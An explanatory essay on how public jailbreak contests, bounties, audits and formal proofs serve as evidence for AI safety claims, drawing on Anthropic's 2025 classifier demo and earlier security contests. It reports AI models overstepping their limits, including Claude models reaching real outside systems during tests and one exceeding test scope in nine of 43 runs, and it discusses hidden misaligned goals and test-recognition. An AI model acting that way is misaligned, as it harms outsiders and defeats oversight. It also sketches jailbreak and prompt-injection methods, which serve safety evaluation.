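# Public Demonstrations as Evidence for AI Safety Claims

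## What a public demonstration of AI safety is

A public demonstration of AI safety is a display or test of an AI system that people outside the developer can watch, try or repeat, and that somebody offers as evidence for a claim about the system's safety. The claim is usually that something can't happen, such as that nobody can get a company's chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, or that no web page can trick its AI assistant into forwarding the user's email. Developers also test such claims privately and publish the results in their own reports, which outsiders mostly have to take on trust. In a public demonstration, outsiders can see for themselves how the system behaves, and the developer often invites them to attack it.

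Outside checks are useful because safety measures sometimes fail. The research organization FAR.AI tested the most capable models against readily accessible attacks for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It focused on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. These fields include the two where developers have put the most effort into safeguards, yet several models fell short of what FAR.AI calls a minimal standard.

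### Terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security, and an imaginary bakery can illustrate all of it. The bakery runs a chatbot that takes orders and answers questions. Its only restriction is that it must not reveal the bakery's ten secret recipes.

A *safeguard* is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, which in the bakery example means giving away a recipe. The owner might train the chatbot to decline recipe requests, filter its answers, or read the chat logs every evening. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), AI developers increasingly combine safeguards during training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that the failure of one does less damage.

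A *classifier* is a smaller model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it rates as harmful. The bakery's classifier would allow a warning about nuts but block a list of quantities. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. If the bakery's classifier also blocked the warning about nuts, that would be *over-refusal*, the blocking of harmless requests. Anyone judging a demonstration needs to know the over-refusal rate, because no attack would succeed against a chatbot that refused every request.

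A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Suppose a chatbot is supposed to keep ten recipes secret, and a customer gets the cinnamon bun recipe by asking for a bedtime story in which a baker reads it aloud. A *universal jailbreak* is a single method that works on all or most of the harmful requests in a domain, though the threshold for "most" varies by test. The bedtime story would be universal if the customer could get all ten recipes by changing only the name of the cake. Developers worry about universal jailbreaks in particular because a dangerous project would require many answers, and a jailbreak that yields only one may not help much.

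In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI agent will read, to make the agent act against its user. Suppose the bakery's chatbot is an agent, meaning that it can act, and orders flour by itself. A dishonest flour merchant could attack it without talking to it, by hiding on his price page an instruction for any AI that reads the page to double the order. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the user.

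*Red teaming* means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. For example, the owner might ask her cousins to spend a Sunday trying to get the recipes out of the chatbot. If she also promises a hundred euros to whoever succeeds, she has set a *bounty*, a payment for a valid break of the system. She will need to define "valid" so that a cousin who already knows the bun recipe can't claim the money without getting it from the chatbot.

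The last element is the *threat model*, a statement of who the attacker is, what they know, what they can do and what they want. The bakery's might describe a customer who has a chat window, knows the names of the cakes and wants the recipes. It would not cover the night cleaner, who can open the drawer where the recipes are kept. The US standards agency NIST (2025) similarly classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's level of access makes a large difference for language models, the programs behind chatbots. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who see only the model's final text, attackers who also see the probabilities it assigned to possible outputs, and "white-box" attackers, who know everything about the model, including its internal parameters.

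### Five forms of demonstration

Demonstrations come in five main forms, listed below roughly in order of how much an outsider can check, from least to most.

The weakest kind of public demonstration is a recorded or staged showing. The chatbot declines a series of prompts, either in a video the developer posts or on stage as an employee types them. Viewers see only the attempts the developer chose. They cannot add their own, and they cannot know how many attempts came before.

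In a hands-on demo, the developer puts the system on a web page and lets visitors type what they like. The advantage is that visitors can try inputs nobody picked in advance. But each visitor sees only their own attempts, so unless the developer publishes the rest, outsiders can't know how many people tried to break the system, how skilled they were, or whether any of them succeeded. Skilled attackers also have little reason to spend a week on it.

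A timed prize contest adds written rules, a target, a deadline and money. Anthropic's 2025 demonstration opened as an unpaid demo and became such a contest two days later, when the company added cash prizes. The written rules let outsiders compare the result with the developer's advance definition of a break, and a winner has a strong reason to come forward. Outsiders still usually depend on the organizer for the grading and totals.

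A standing bounty has no closing date. Attackers can try again when someone invents a new technique or the developer changes the system, so the claim stays open to refutation. But some bounties admit only invited researchers, and some forbid them to publish what they find, so an outsider may be able to check less than in an open contest that lasted a week.

Released code or weights let outsiders check the most. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model without asking permission. Testers can do their own grading, inspect the model's internals (white-box access), and retest exactly the same system years later. However, their tests cover only the released files. A company that sells access to a model over the internet may add classifiers and account monitoring that do not come with the weights. Someone who holds the weights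 can also retrain the model until it stops refusing requests, which an ordinary customer of an online service cannot do. A thorough test of released weights may therefore not show how safe the online product is.

### The asymmetry between a break and survival

Suppose the bakery claims that nobody can get the recipes out of its chatbot. One confirmed break makes the claim false, however many attempts failed before it. A week without a break could mean that no method exists or that nobody has found one yet. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, treats this as a basic feature of computer security. People can observe that a system is insecure, but no observation establishes that an arbitrary system is secure. Herley mentions that he had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This does not show that the password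 is safe. He is more interested in the fact that it could never refute someone who insists that the password is unsafe.

A claim with a time limit, such as "Nobody will get all ten recipes between Monday and Sunday under these rules," can come true in front of witnesses, and Herley restricts his argument to claims without a stated interval. The time limit gives a contest a clear verdict, but customers and regulators also want to know whether the claim will hold after Sunday. Threat models have a similar limitation. A developer can list security goals and verify that the system meets them, but an attacker may do something the list doesn't cover, as the night cleaner does.

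Herley also points out that one break refutes the claim that a safeguard is *sufficient*, but no possible observation refutes the claim that it is *necessary*. If the bakery switched off its classifier and a month passed without incident, someone who believed the classifier was necessary could still answer that the thieves had yet to turn up. A demonstration can therefore count for or against the claim that a set of safeguards is enough, but it tells people much less about whether the developer needs all of them.

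Whether a successful attack refutes a developer's safety claim also depends on how the claim is worded. A single success refutes "nobody can do this", but it does not refute "fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeds".

### Severe tests

Surviving a test can still be evidence of safety, and people rely on bridges and vaccines for this reason. The strength of the evidence depends on how good the test was at finding flaws, an idea central to the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of evidence. A *severe test* is one that would probably have exposed the flaw if it were there. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) gives two conditions: the result must agree with the claim, and it must be highly probable that the claim would not have passed so well if it were false. Any demonstration in which nobody breaks the system meets the first condition, but the second is much harder to meet.

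Mayo's everyday example, from the book extract *Excursion 1 Tour I (2nd stop)* (2018), concerns her own weight. Before a trip to Britain, she weighs herself on two scales at home and one at her doctor's office. All three show the extra three pounds when she holds three copies of a one-pound book. When she comes back, every scale shows a gain of four or five pounds, and the books still weigh what they should. She concludes that she has gained about four pounds. The books make this convincing because scales that correctly register three known pounds are unlikely to go wrong only when the weight is unknown. If she had only checked whether a loose winter coat still buttoned, she could have gained ten pounds without noticing.

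The bakery could use the same method by giving the cousins a second chatbot with a hole the owner has planted. Their failure to break the real chatbot is some evidence that it is safe if they find the planted hole by lunchtime, but very little if they miss it. Even if they find it, they may still overlook a hole that is harder to find.

Mayo's Texas marksman is at the opposite extreme. He fires at the side of a barn and then paints a bull's-eye around the tightest cluster of holes. The holes fit perfectly with the claim that he can shoot, but they would have done so even if he had fired with his eyes shut. A video of refusals that the developer selected after the session has the same defect.

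Mayo notes in a footnote that sincere effort does not make a test severe, which matters when press releases cite thousands of hours of attacks. Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally shown attack success rates (successful attacks divided by attempts) near zero. When they adapted the attacks to each defense, the rate rose above 90% for most of them. This does not imply that the original testers acted in bad faith. The original tests could produce a rate near zero even for a weak defense, so that result was poor evidence that a defense was strong.

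Comparisons can mislead in a similar way. Mayo observes that seeing one white swan refutes the theory that all swans are black but barely tests the theory that 90% of swans are white. The better of two hypotheses may still be a bad one. If a model resists more attacks with a classifier than without it, the demonstration supports the claim that the classifier helps, but it falls far short of showing that the classifier will hold against a determined attacker.

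Many Bayesian statisticians reject Mayo's account. They hold that the evidence depends only on how probable the observed results are under the rival hypotheses, so the experimenters' plan for when to stop is irrelevant. The dispute hardly matters in the plainest cases. If a weak system would have survived the test anyway, survival is about as probable for a weak system as for a strong one, and on either view we learn almost nothing from it. The two views differ when, for example, an organizer watches the attack success rate and ends the test when it happens to dip, which Mayo would count against the result.

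### Three meanings of "reproducible"

People who announce a break often add that it is reproducible, and the word has at least three meanings.

Reproducing a demonstration may mean that the same attack works again, so that the customer sends the same prompts to the same chatbot and gets the recipe a second time. A prompt that worked once can fail later, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and the owner may have changed the chatbot. It may also mean that another team gets the same result using the first team's prompts, settings and grading instructions. Or it may mean that another team, told only that the chatbot can be made to give out the recipes, devises its own attacks and reaches the same conclusion.

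The technical names for these are used inconsistently. *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (Plesser, 2018) traces one usage to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, for whom "reproducing" meant running the same software on the same data. The computing society ACM used the word for a second team building everything itself. In 2020, ACM swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" to match other fields (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*).

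| What happens | Claerbout | ACM until May 2020 | ACM since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same team gets its result again | no separate term | repeatability | repeatability |
| Another team gets it with the same method | reproducibility | replicability | reproducibility |
| Another team gets it with its own method | replicability | reproducibility | replicability |

The safest course is to spell out who repeated what, and on which version of the system.

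The result determines which meaning matters most. If an attack broke the system, another team only has to make the same attack work under the stated rules to confirm that "nobody can do this" is false. If the system withstood the attacks, a second team that resends the same failed prompts and also fails learns hardly anything new about it. If that team fails with its own new attacks, the claim has passed a more severe test than before.

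## Deciding whether a public test can support the claim

Before a developer invites the public to attack a system, it should ask whether the test could expose the flaw if the safety claim were false. For some claims, no public test could, however large the prize. Security researchers argued about what public tests can show long before anyone offered money for a jailbreak, and the best-known skeptic is the cryptographer Bruce Schneier.

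### Schneier's case against cracking contests

In the 1990s, companies often offered large sums to anyone who could break their firewall or encryption, then advertised the unclaimed prize as proof that the product was secure. Schneier (1998) called this a fallacy in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* and gave three reasons.

Bruce Schneier thought the rules of cipher-breaking contests were usually unfair. When cryptographers study a cipher, they assume that the attacker knows everything about it except the key, and they are interested in any result that shows it to be weaker than advertised. A contest sponsor typically hands out one encrypted file, keeps the method secret and pays only for the decrypted text. In the mid-1980s, the designers of a cipher called FEAL ran a contest of this sort, and nobody won. Cryptographers nevertheless broke FEAL repeatedly, by several methods, so the contest's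 outcome did not distinguish it from a good cipher.

Schneier also objected that nobody controls the work. If ten people each spend 100 hours attacking a target, the sponsor can advertise 1,000 hours of attacks, even though all ten may have tried the same few ideas and perhaps none of them was skilled.

His remaining complaint was about money. He conservatively estimated that a competent codebreaker charges $125 an hour, so $10,000 pays for 80 hours, or two working weeks, which he considered too short even to dig through the code. A prize of $100,000 pays for 20 weeks and $1 million for about four years, but only if the attacker wins. An attacker who gives herself a one-in-ten chance should value the $100,000 prize at $10,000, which again pays for only two weeks. She also has to consider that the sponsor might not pay. Schneier expected good analysts to prefer paid work, or systems they could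 publish a paper about.

A reply on the Cypherpunks mailing list added that a successful attacker may not tell anyone. Some people who could win would do better to wait until the product ships and then exploit the flaw. Schneier's own analogy, in which he offers $10,000 to the first person who breaks into his home and steals a book, allows for this. If nobody claims the money, maybe no competent burglar heard about the offer, or one forged the title to the house instead. Or maybe one got in and decided to come back when there was something more valuable to take.

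Schneier measured trustworthiness by the amount of expert analysis a system had received, which for the best ciphers meant years or decades. He did accept a few contests. He thought the RSA factoring challenges were useful because mathematicians already wanted to factor large numbers and the prizes only drew attention to the work. He was also running his own contest, with $10,000 for the best criticism of his cipher Twofish. He had published the whole cipher and did not define in advance what would count as a winning attack, so a partial result could win.

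Not all of his objections apply equally to chatbots. Anyone can start attacking a chatbot within minutes, with no reverse engineering, so a given prize probably attracts more attempts. Keeping the classifier's inner workings secret is also less unfair than hiding a cipher, if the claim is about ordinary customers, who don't know them either. But the organizer still doesn't know how hard people tried, and someone who wants instructions for a nerve agent has good reason not to report a working jailbreak.

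### The music industry's challenge of 2000

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music-industry companies, ran a contest that had most of the faults Schneier described, but the attackers still did well.

From September 15 to October 8, 2000, SDMI invited the public to defeat six technologies for preventing music piracy. Four were watermarks, subtle changes to a recording that software can detect but listeners can't hear. For each watermark, contestants received one song with and without the mark, and a second song only in its marked version. They had to remove the mark from the second song without spoiling the sound, then send the file to an automatic checker, which SDMI called an oracle.

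A group of academics defeated all four watermarks, and the oracles confirmed it by email. *Reading Between the Lines*, by Craver, McGregor and colleagues, describes attacks that needed only standard signal processing, such as raising or lowering the pitch of the music by about a quarter tone. The group had no documentation and no copy of the software that inserted or detected the marks, and they point out that a real pirate would have had more to work with. Their lack of information would have made the watermarks' survival nearly worthless as evidence, but it makes the break more convincing, because pirates could presumably do at least as well.

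The researchers could barely test the other two technologies. One technology's oracle returned "invalid" even for samples that SDMI had supplied as correct. They reported the fault, and SDMI never repaired it. SDMI provided no music for the other technology, so they didn't try to break it. Anyone who counted only confirmed breaks could have listed both as unbroken. The set-up also excluded a realistic attack on the watermarks. The researchers suspected that each mark had a fragile part that compression would damage, revealing that a file had been copied. A pirate could have repaired that part and left the rest of the mark in place, but the oracles accepted only files with no detectable mark.

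The two sides also disagreed about how many technologies had been broken. Schneier (2001), in *Gimmicks Won't Protect Your Digital Assets from Being Copied*, reported that the researchers claimed four breaks and SDMI admitted two. They disagreed partly about whether the altered songs still sounded good enough, which human listeners have to judge. Schneier asked why anybody should trust the remaining technologies even if SDMI was right about the count.

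To collect the $10,000 prize, winners also had to sign a confidentiality agreement that barred them from discussing what they had found, so Craver and colleagues turned the money down in order to publish. In April 2001, shortly before the team was due to present the paper at a workshop in Pittsburgh, SDMI's lawyer sent them a letter warning that disclosure could expose them to action under US copyright law (quoted in Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*). On April 26, Felten (2001), a Princeton professor on the team, told the workshop that they would not be presenting. The team presented the paper later that year at a security conference in Washington. According to IT World Canada, Felten called this a partial victory because he expected the organizations behind the pressure to continue.

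The Cypherpunks objection was about attackers who stay silent for their own profit. SDMI's terms show that a sponsor can also buy silence. If every successful team had taken the money, the public would have had only SDMI's word for how many of its technologies had failed. An AI developer may have good reasons not to publish a working jailbreak, but it can still let winners say that they won, which system they beat, and under what rules, because a contest that forbids this gives outsiders very little evidence.

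### Telegram's contest of 2013

In December 2013 the messaging company Telegram offered $200,000 in bitcoin to the first person who could read messages protected by its own encryption protocol. Every day one account sent another a message containing a secret email address, and Telegram published the encrypted traffic. To win, a contestant had to recover the address and write to it. Telegram had also published a description of the protocol, which avoided one of the faults Schneier had criticized. The contest closed in March 2014 without a winner.

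The rules let contestants watch the traffic but not alter messages on the way, impersonate Telegram's server, or choose texts for the system to encrypt and study the results. Real attackers do all of these things, and cryptographers expect a modern protocol to withstand them. The cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike responded by publishing a protocol deliberately built from components known to be weak and challenging Telegram to break it under the same rules. Because a bad protocol would probably survive the contest too, as Marlinspike meant to show, the contest was not a severe test in Mayo's sense.

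A much more useful result came from outside the contest. Within days of the announcement, a Russian developer who had read the protocol's description found that whoever controlled Telegram's server could secretly read the app's "secret chats". The contest rules did not cover attacks that required control of the server, but Telegram fixed the flaw and paid him $100,000. The following year it ran a second contest that let entrants interfere with the traffic, and again nobody won.

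An AI developer could make the same mistake by limiting each contestant to one message, when real users can hold long conversations and open many accounts. The developer would then have to say that the result supports only a claim about single messages.

### The 2007 proposal for independent challenges

SDMI and Telegram both ran contests on their own technology and wrote the rules themselves. In *Quantifying the Strength of Security Systems* (USENIX HotSec workshop, 2007), Lie and Satyanarayanan agreed with Schneier's criticisms of such contests but attributed the problems to how companies ran them. They argued that an independent organization could use public challenges alongside conventional analysis to measure how secure a product is.

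Under one certification scheme, a vendor brings its product to a certifier, which could be a company, a nonprofit or a government agency. The vendor specifies the attacker's goal and constraints, the length of the challenge, and the size of the reward. The certifier's experts audit the product first, and the process stops if they find a flaw. Otherwise the certifier opens the challenge and pays the first person who succeeds. If nobody does, it issues a certificate that records the scenario, the duration and the reward. The certificate expires after a few years because attack methods improve.

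The certifier would fund the rewards much as an insurer funds claims, by charging each vendor a fee proportional to the reward but smaller than it. Suppose the fee is $30,000 and the reward $200,000. Leaving aside the cost of audits, the certifier breaks even on public challenges if attackers break 15% of the products it puts forward. It also keeps the fee when its own audit finds a flaw, so it has a reason to audit well. Lie and Satyanarayanan hoped that such a fund could pay rewards of several times a typical yearly salary. They also noted that a vendor could cheat by planting a backdoor, telling a friend about it and splitting the reward, so the certifier would have to know its vendors and restrict new ones to small sums.

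The proposal best answers the complaint about unfair rules. One organization judges everyone, competing products face similar scenarios, and each scenario should resemble one a real attacker might encounter. But the vendor still proposes the scenario, so the certifier must be willing to reject one like Telegram's. Larger rewards partly answer the complaint about incentives, though an attacker who works for months and comes second still earns nothing.

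The scheme does less to address uncontrolled analysis. The audit ensures that some competent people have examined the product, but nobody knows how much work the public puts in afterwards. The certificate records how much money was on offer and for how long, which is only a rough guide to that work. Lie and Satyanarayanan acknowledge that the relationship is unknown, and doubt that surviving ten months makes a product ten times as secure as surviving one, or that a $1 million reward attracts ten times as many attackers as $100,000. Their certificates could therefore help a buyer rank similar products, but would not measure security the way an engineer measures the load a beam can bear.

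The paper predicts that attackers who find a break will report it quickly rather than stay silent, for fear that somebody else will report it first. This is plausible for people who want the reward, but not for a spy or for a criminal who can earn more by using the flaw.

### Which AI safety claims outsiders can test

Even a perfectly run contest is useful only if outsiders can access what the claim is about and recognize a failure when they cause one.

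Claims about resistance to misuse usually meet both conditions. If a company says its public chatbot won't explain how to make a nerve agent, contestants can attack the same chatbot that customers use, and an expert can check the answer. The same goes for indirect prompt injection. If an assistant forwards a test user's email because a web page told it to, anybody can see that the attack worked.

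Claims about containment, meaning that an AI agent can't get out of the closed environment in which it runs, are harder to test. Outsiders can attack a copy of that environment, or put their own agents inside and see whether any escape, but the copy may differ from the original. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. A contest on a correctly configured copy would not have revealed the problem. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of test runs, and the fourth while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

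Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a safeguard is running everywhere it should be. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers against biological weapons were missing from contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. Members of the public could have attacked the ordinary product the whole time without learning anything about the contractors' version, and the gap became known because Anthropic disclosed it.

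Public tests are weakest at testing the claim that a model has no hidden misaligned goals, meaning goals that its developers did not intend and that the model conceals. A capable model with such goals would behave well whenever it suspected it was being tested, so a month of good behavior in public is about equally likely whether the claim is true or false. A bounty would not help much, because contestants see only the model's outputs, and a sinister answer might come from role play or an ordinary mistake.

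Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore relies on inside information. It argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, based on experience with earlier models, training processes designed to be adversarial, and the way the company trained its current models. It acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. Public use also provides some evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident, though such a record is weaker evidence against patient concealment than against crude misbehavior.

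### What an audit can see

For claims like these, someone has to look inside the company. Three METR researchers did so on a small scale in October 2026, when their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

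The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, and some examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would have overrated the monitoring. A public contest would not have corrected the mistake, because outsiders can't attack a system that monitors how a company uses its own models.

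Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the written report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any of the text, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

Auditors can also catch simpler errors. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) noticed that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR considered the report's evidence inadequate, but accepted the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low because later evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it.

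By autumn METR had much better access. Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reported that Anthropic had given six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team and could not veto what they published about risk. Anthropic could still redact confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators state that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's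 early warning threshold. Better access gave METR a firmer basis for its judgment, but the public still had to trust much of that judgment without seeing the evidence.

Some critics doubt that METR deserves this trust. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Its published criticisms show that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. But Gyges has a point about dependence, because when an auditor works by permission, outsiders can't tell how much the wish to keep that permission affects what it publishes.

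### Choosing the test

In vetted private testing, the developer gives selected experts access that would be too dangerous to give everybody, such as a model with its safeguards switched off. The UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in this way. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organizations. Because the runs were controlled and repeated, the testers could calculate how often this happened, which isn't possible in a contest with an unknown number of attempts. The case also shows that private tests can do harm when the model has internet access, which the institute had deliberately left on.

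A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system has a precisely stated property. Suppose the bakery's ordering agent can buy flour only through a small program that rejects any order above 50 kilos. The bakery could prove that no single order will exceed the limit, whatever a dishonest merchant writes on his page. The proof would not rule out the agent placing the same order twenty times, unless the property also covered repeated orders. It is much harder to prove that a chatbot never gives a harmful answer, because someone would first have to define "harmful" mathematically.

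Developers can combine these methods, as Lie and Satyanarayanan do when they put an audit before the public challenge. The choice depends mainly on what a failure would look like and who could see it.

| Kind of test | Claims it suits | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public contest | The public product resists jailbreaks or prompt injections | Many people bring different ideas, and winners can speak for themselves if the rules allow it | Nobody knows how hard people tried, and a successful attacker may stay silent |
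| Vetted private testing | A model lacks a dangerous ability, or behaves well with its safeguards off | The testers have known skills and can record and repeat their attempts | The public depends on the testers' account |
| Independent audit | A model has no hidden misaligned goals, or safeguards and monitoring work inside the company | Auditors can examine logs, training records and unpublished incidents | The developer usually controls access and may redact the evidence |
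| Formal guarantee | Ordinary software around the model enforces an exact limit, such as a cap on spending | The proof covers every input within its assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet | An attacker may do something outside the assumptions |

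## Stating the claim and the rules: Anthropic's 2025 jailbreak demonstration

A developer that chooses a public contest should write down the claim and the rules before the first attack. If it decides afterward what counted as a break, it is like Mayo's marksman, painting the bull's-eye after firing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* makes this the first of five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent, which attackers it has in mind, and what it assumes about them. The institute suggests starting from a company's existing policies. A policy such as "Users may not use the model for cyberattacks" is a rule for customers, so no test of the model could show it to be false. To make it testable, the developer can restate it as a claim about the system, such as "The safeguards prevent users from using the model for cyberattacks," which one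 successful user would refute.

### What to fix before anyone attacks

The rules have to settle at least the following points. The last column gives possible answers for the bakery's chatbot.

| Item | What to write down | The bakery's answer |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model, the classifiers and the software that connects them, with version numbers | The ordering chatbot and its recipe filter as they stand on Monday morning |
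| Harm | What the safeguards must prevent | Giving away any of the ten secret recipes |
| Attacker | Access, knowledge and tools | A customer with a chat window, the names of the cakes and as many chats as they like |
| Success | How many targets, in how much detail, by how many methods, and who decides | One method that yields eight recipes with all the ingredients and quantities, as judged by a baker from another town |
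| Duration | When the test opens and closes | Monday 8:00 to Sunday 20:00 |
| Changes | Whether the developer may patch the defense or ban attackers during the test | No changes and no bans until Sunday evening |
| Over-refusal | The largest acceptable share of blocked harmless requests, and which requests count | One in 200 ordinary questions, and one in 20 questions about ingredients |
| Cost | The largest acceptable increase in computing and waiting time | A tenth more on the monthly bill |

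The owner can reasonably either leave the chatbot unchanged during the week or fix it as she goes. If she leaves it unchanged, everyone attacks the same system and the result applies to that system. If she blocks each trick as it turns up, she also tests how quickly she reacts, which is closer to what a thief would face in ordinary business. But by Sunday the cousins will have attacked several versions of the chatbot, and a trick that failed on Friday might have worked on Monday.

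Over-refusal and cost both matter in judging a jailbreak defense. A chatbot that refused everything would pass any jailbreak test, and a developer can gradually move toward that extreme. A classifier scores each text, and the developer chooses the score at which it blocks. Lowering this threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, so a developer can reduce the attack success rate just by turning away more customers.

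The measured refusal rate depends on which harmless requests the developer counts. The average across all customers may look tiny because few of them ask about chemistry, while the chemists among them are refused constantly. A developer could also run a huge classifier over every message during the test and switch to one that is cheaper to run afterwards, in which case the result would describe a system that no customer uses.

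### How Anthropic trains classifiers from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have gone through several rounds of testing, and the answers to these questions differed each time. Anthropic starts with a *constitution*, which here means a plain-language list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. In the version for chemical weapons, the blocked list includes obtaining restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The allowed list includes school chemistry and common medicines, but also some plainly bad things, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier is only meant to catch chemical weapons.

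A language model that Anthropic has trained to help with anything then writes requests for the items on both lists, along with answers. The researchers multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and they add harmless requests from contractors. They train two classifiers on this material. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks the model's answer as it is being written. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the second classifier estimates whether the full answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses the threshold, the answer stops.

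When a new danger appears, the researchers can edit the lists and generate fresh training data without waiting to collect real examples. When they left out the training examples generated from the allowed list, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks at the same rate of false alarms, probably because they were worse at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

### The prototype bounty

In the summer of 2024, Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased system. The target was the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind prototype classifiers. Participants received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a universal jailbreak had to get answers to all ten. Anthropic invited 405 people and counted 183 as active because they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers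 at least three times. Over two months they spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, which is the low end of an estimate based on usage logs and participants' own reports. The central estimate was 4,720 hours.

An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for detail as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports reached that standard on all ten questions, so Anthropic announced that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Still, nine reports had passing answers to more than six questions, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unguarded model gives, no report passed on more than five questions, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. Anthropic also believes that many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because participants had learned to satisfy the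 grader with long or vaguely related technical text.

One report looked at first like a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a software error that let participants receive up to 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, after the output classifier had raised an alarm, so it did not count the report as a break of the classifiers. This is reasonable if the claim is about the classifiers alone, but if the claim is about a product, the error is part of the system being tested, because a user who gets dangerous instructions through a bug still has them. The rules should specify in advance whether such errors count.

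The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and Anthropic acknowledged that the prototype was impractical. Any sensible limit on over-refusal would have disqualified it before the first attack. The bounty therefore supported a claim about what classifiers can do without such a limit.

### The automated test of the improved version

Anthropic then retrained the classifiers to refuse less and to run on a smaller model. To test them, it generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

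These numbers are much better for a product, but they come from a different system. The bounty covered four kinds of weapons, while the improved classifiers in this test covered only chemical ones. When Anthropic applied the improved method to the bounty's broader rules, the classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic. Nobody had spent 3,000 hours attacking either improved version, so a reader can't credit one system with both the bounty's robustness and the automated test's refusal rate. The automated test also used a different bar for success, since an answer could count if it covered a quarter of the relevant topics.

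The 0.38-point figure also leaves out large differences between users. The classifiers blocked 26% of a set of very hard but harmless chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% of an easier set. Anthropic found that larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, which suggests that the small ones were too weak at chemistry to tell harmless questions from harmful ones.

### The live demo of February 2025

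The public demo ran from February 3 to February 10, 2025. Visitors to a web page could try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the classifiers. The demo had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and an automatic grader decided whether an answer was detailed enough to pass. The first apparent successes were false. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reported on opening day that a bug in the interface let some people move up through the levels without jailbreaking the model.

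On February 5, the third day, Anthropic began offering $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. The Decoder (2025) reported that Jan Leike, an Anthropic researcher, posted on February 9 that someone had broken through every level but nobody had found a universal jailbreak yet. By the time Anthropic published the results on February 13, it had confirmed one universal jailbreak.

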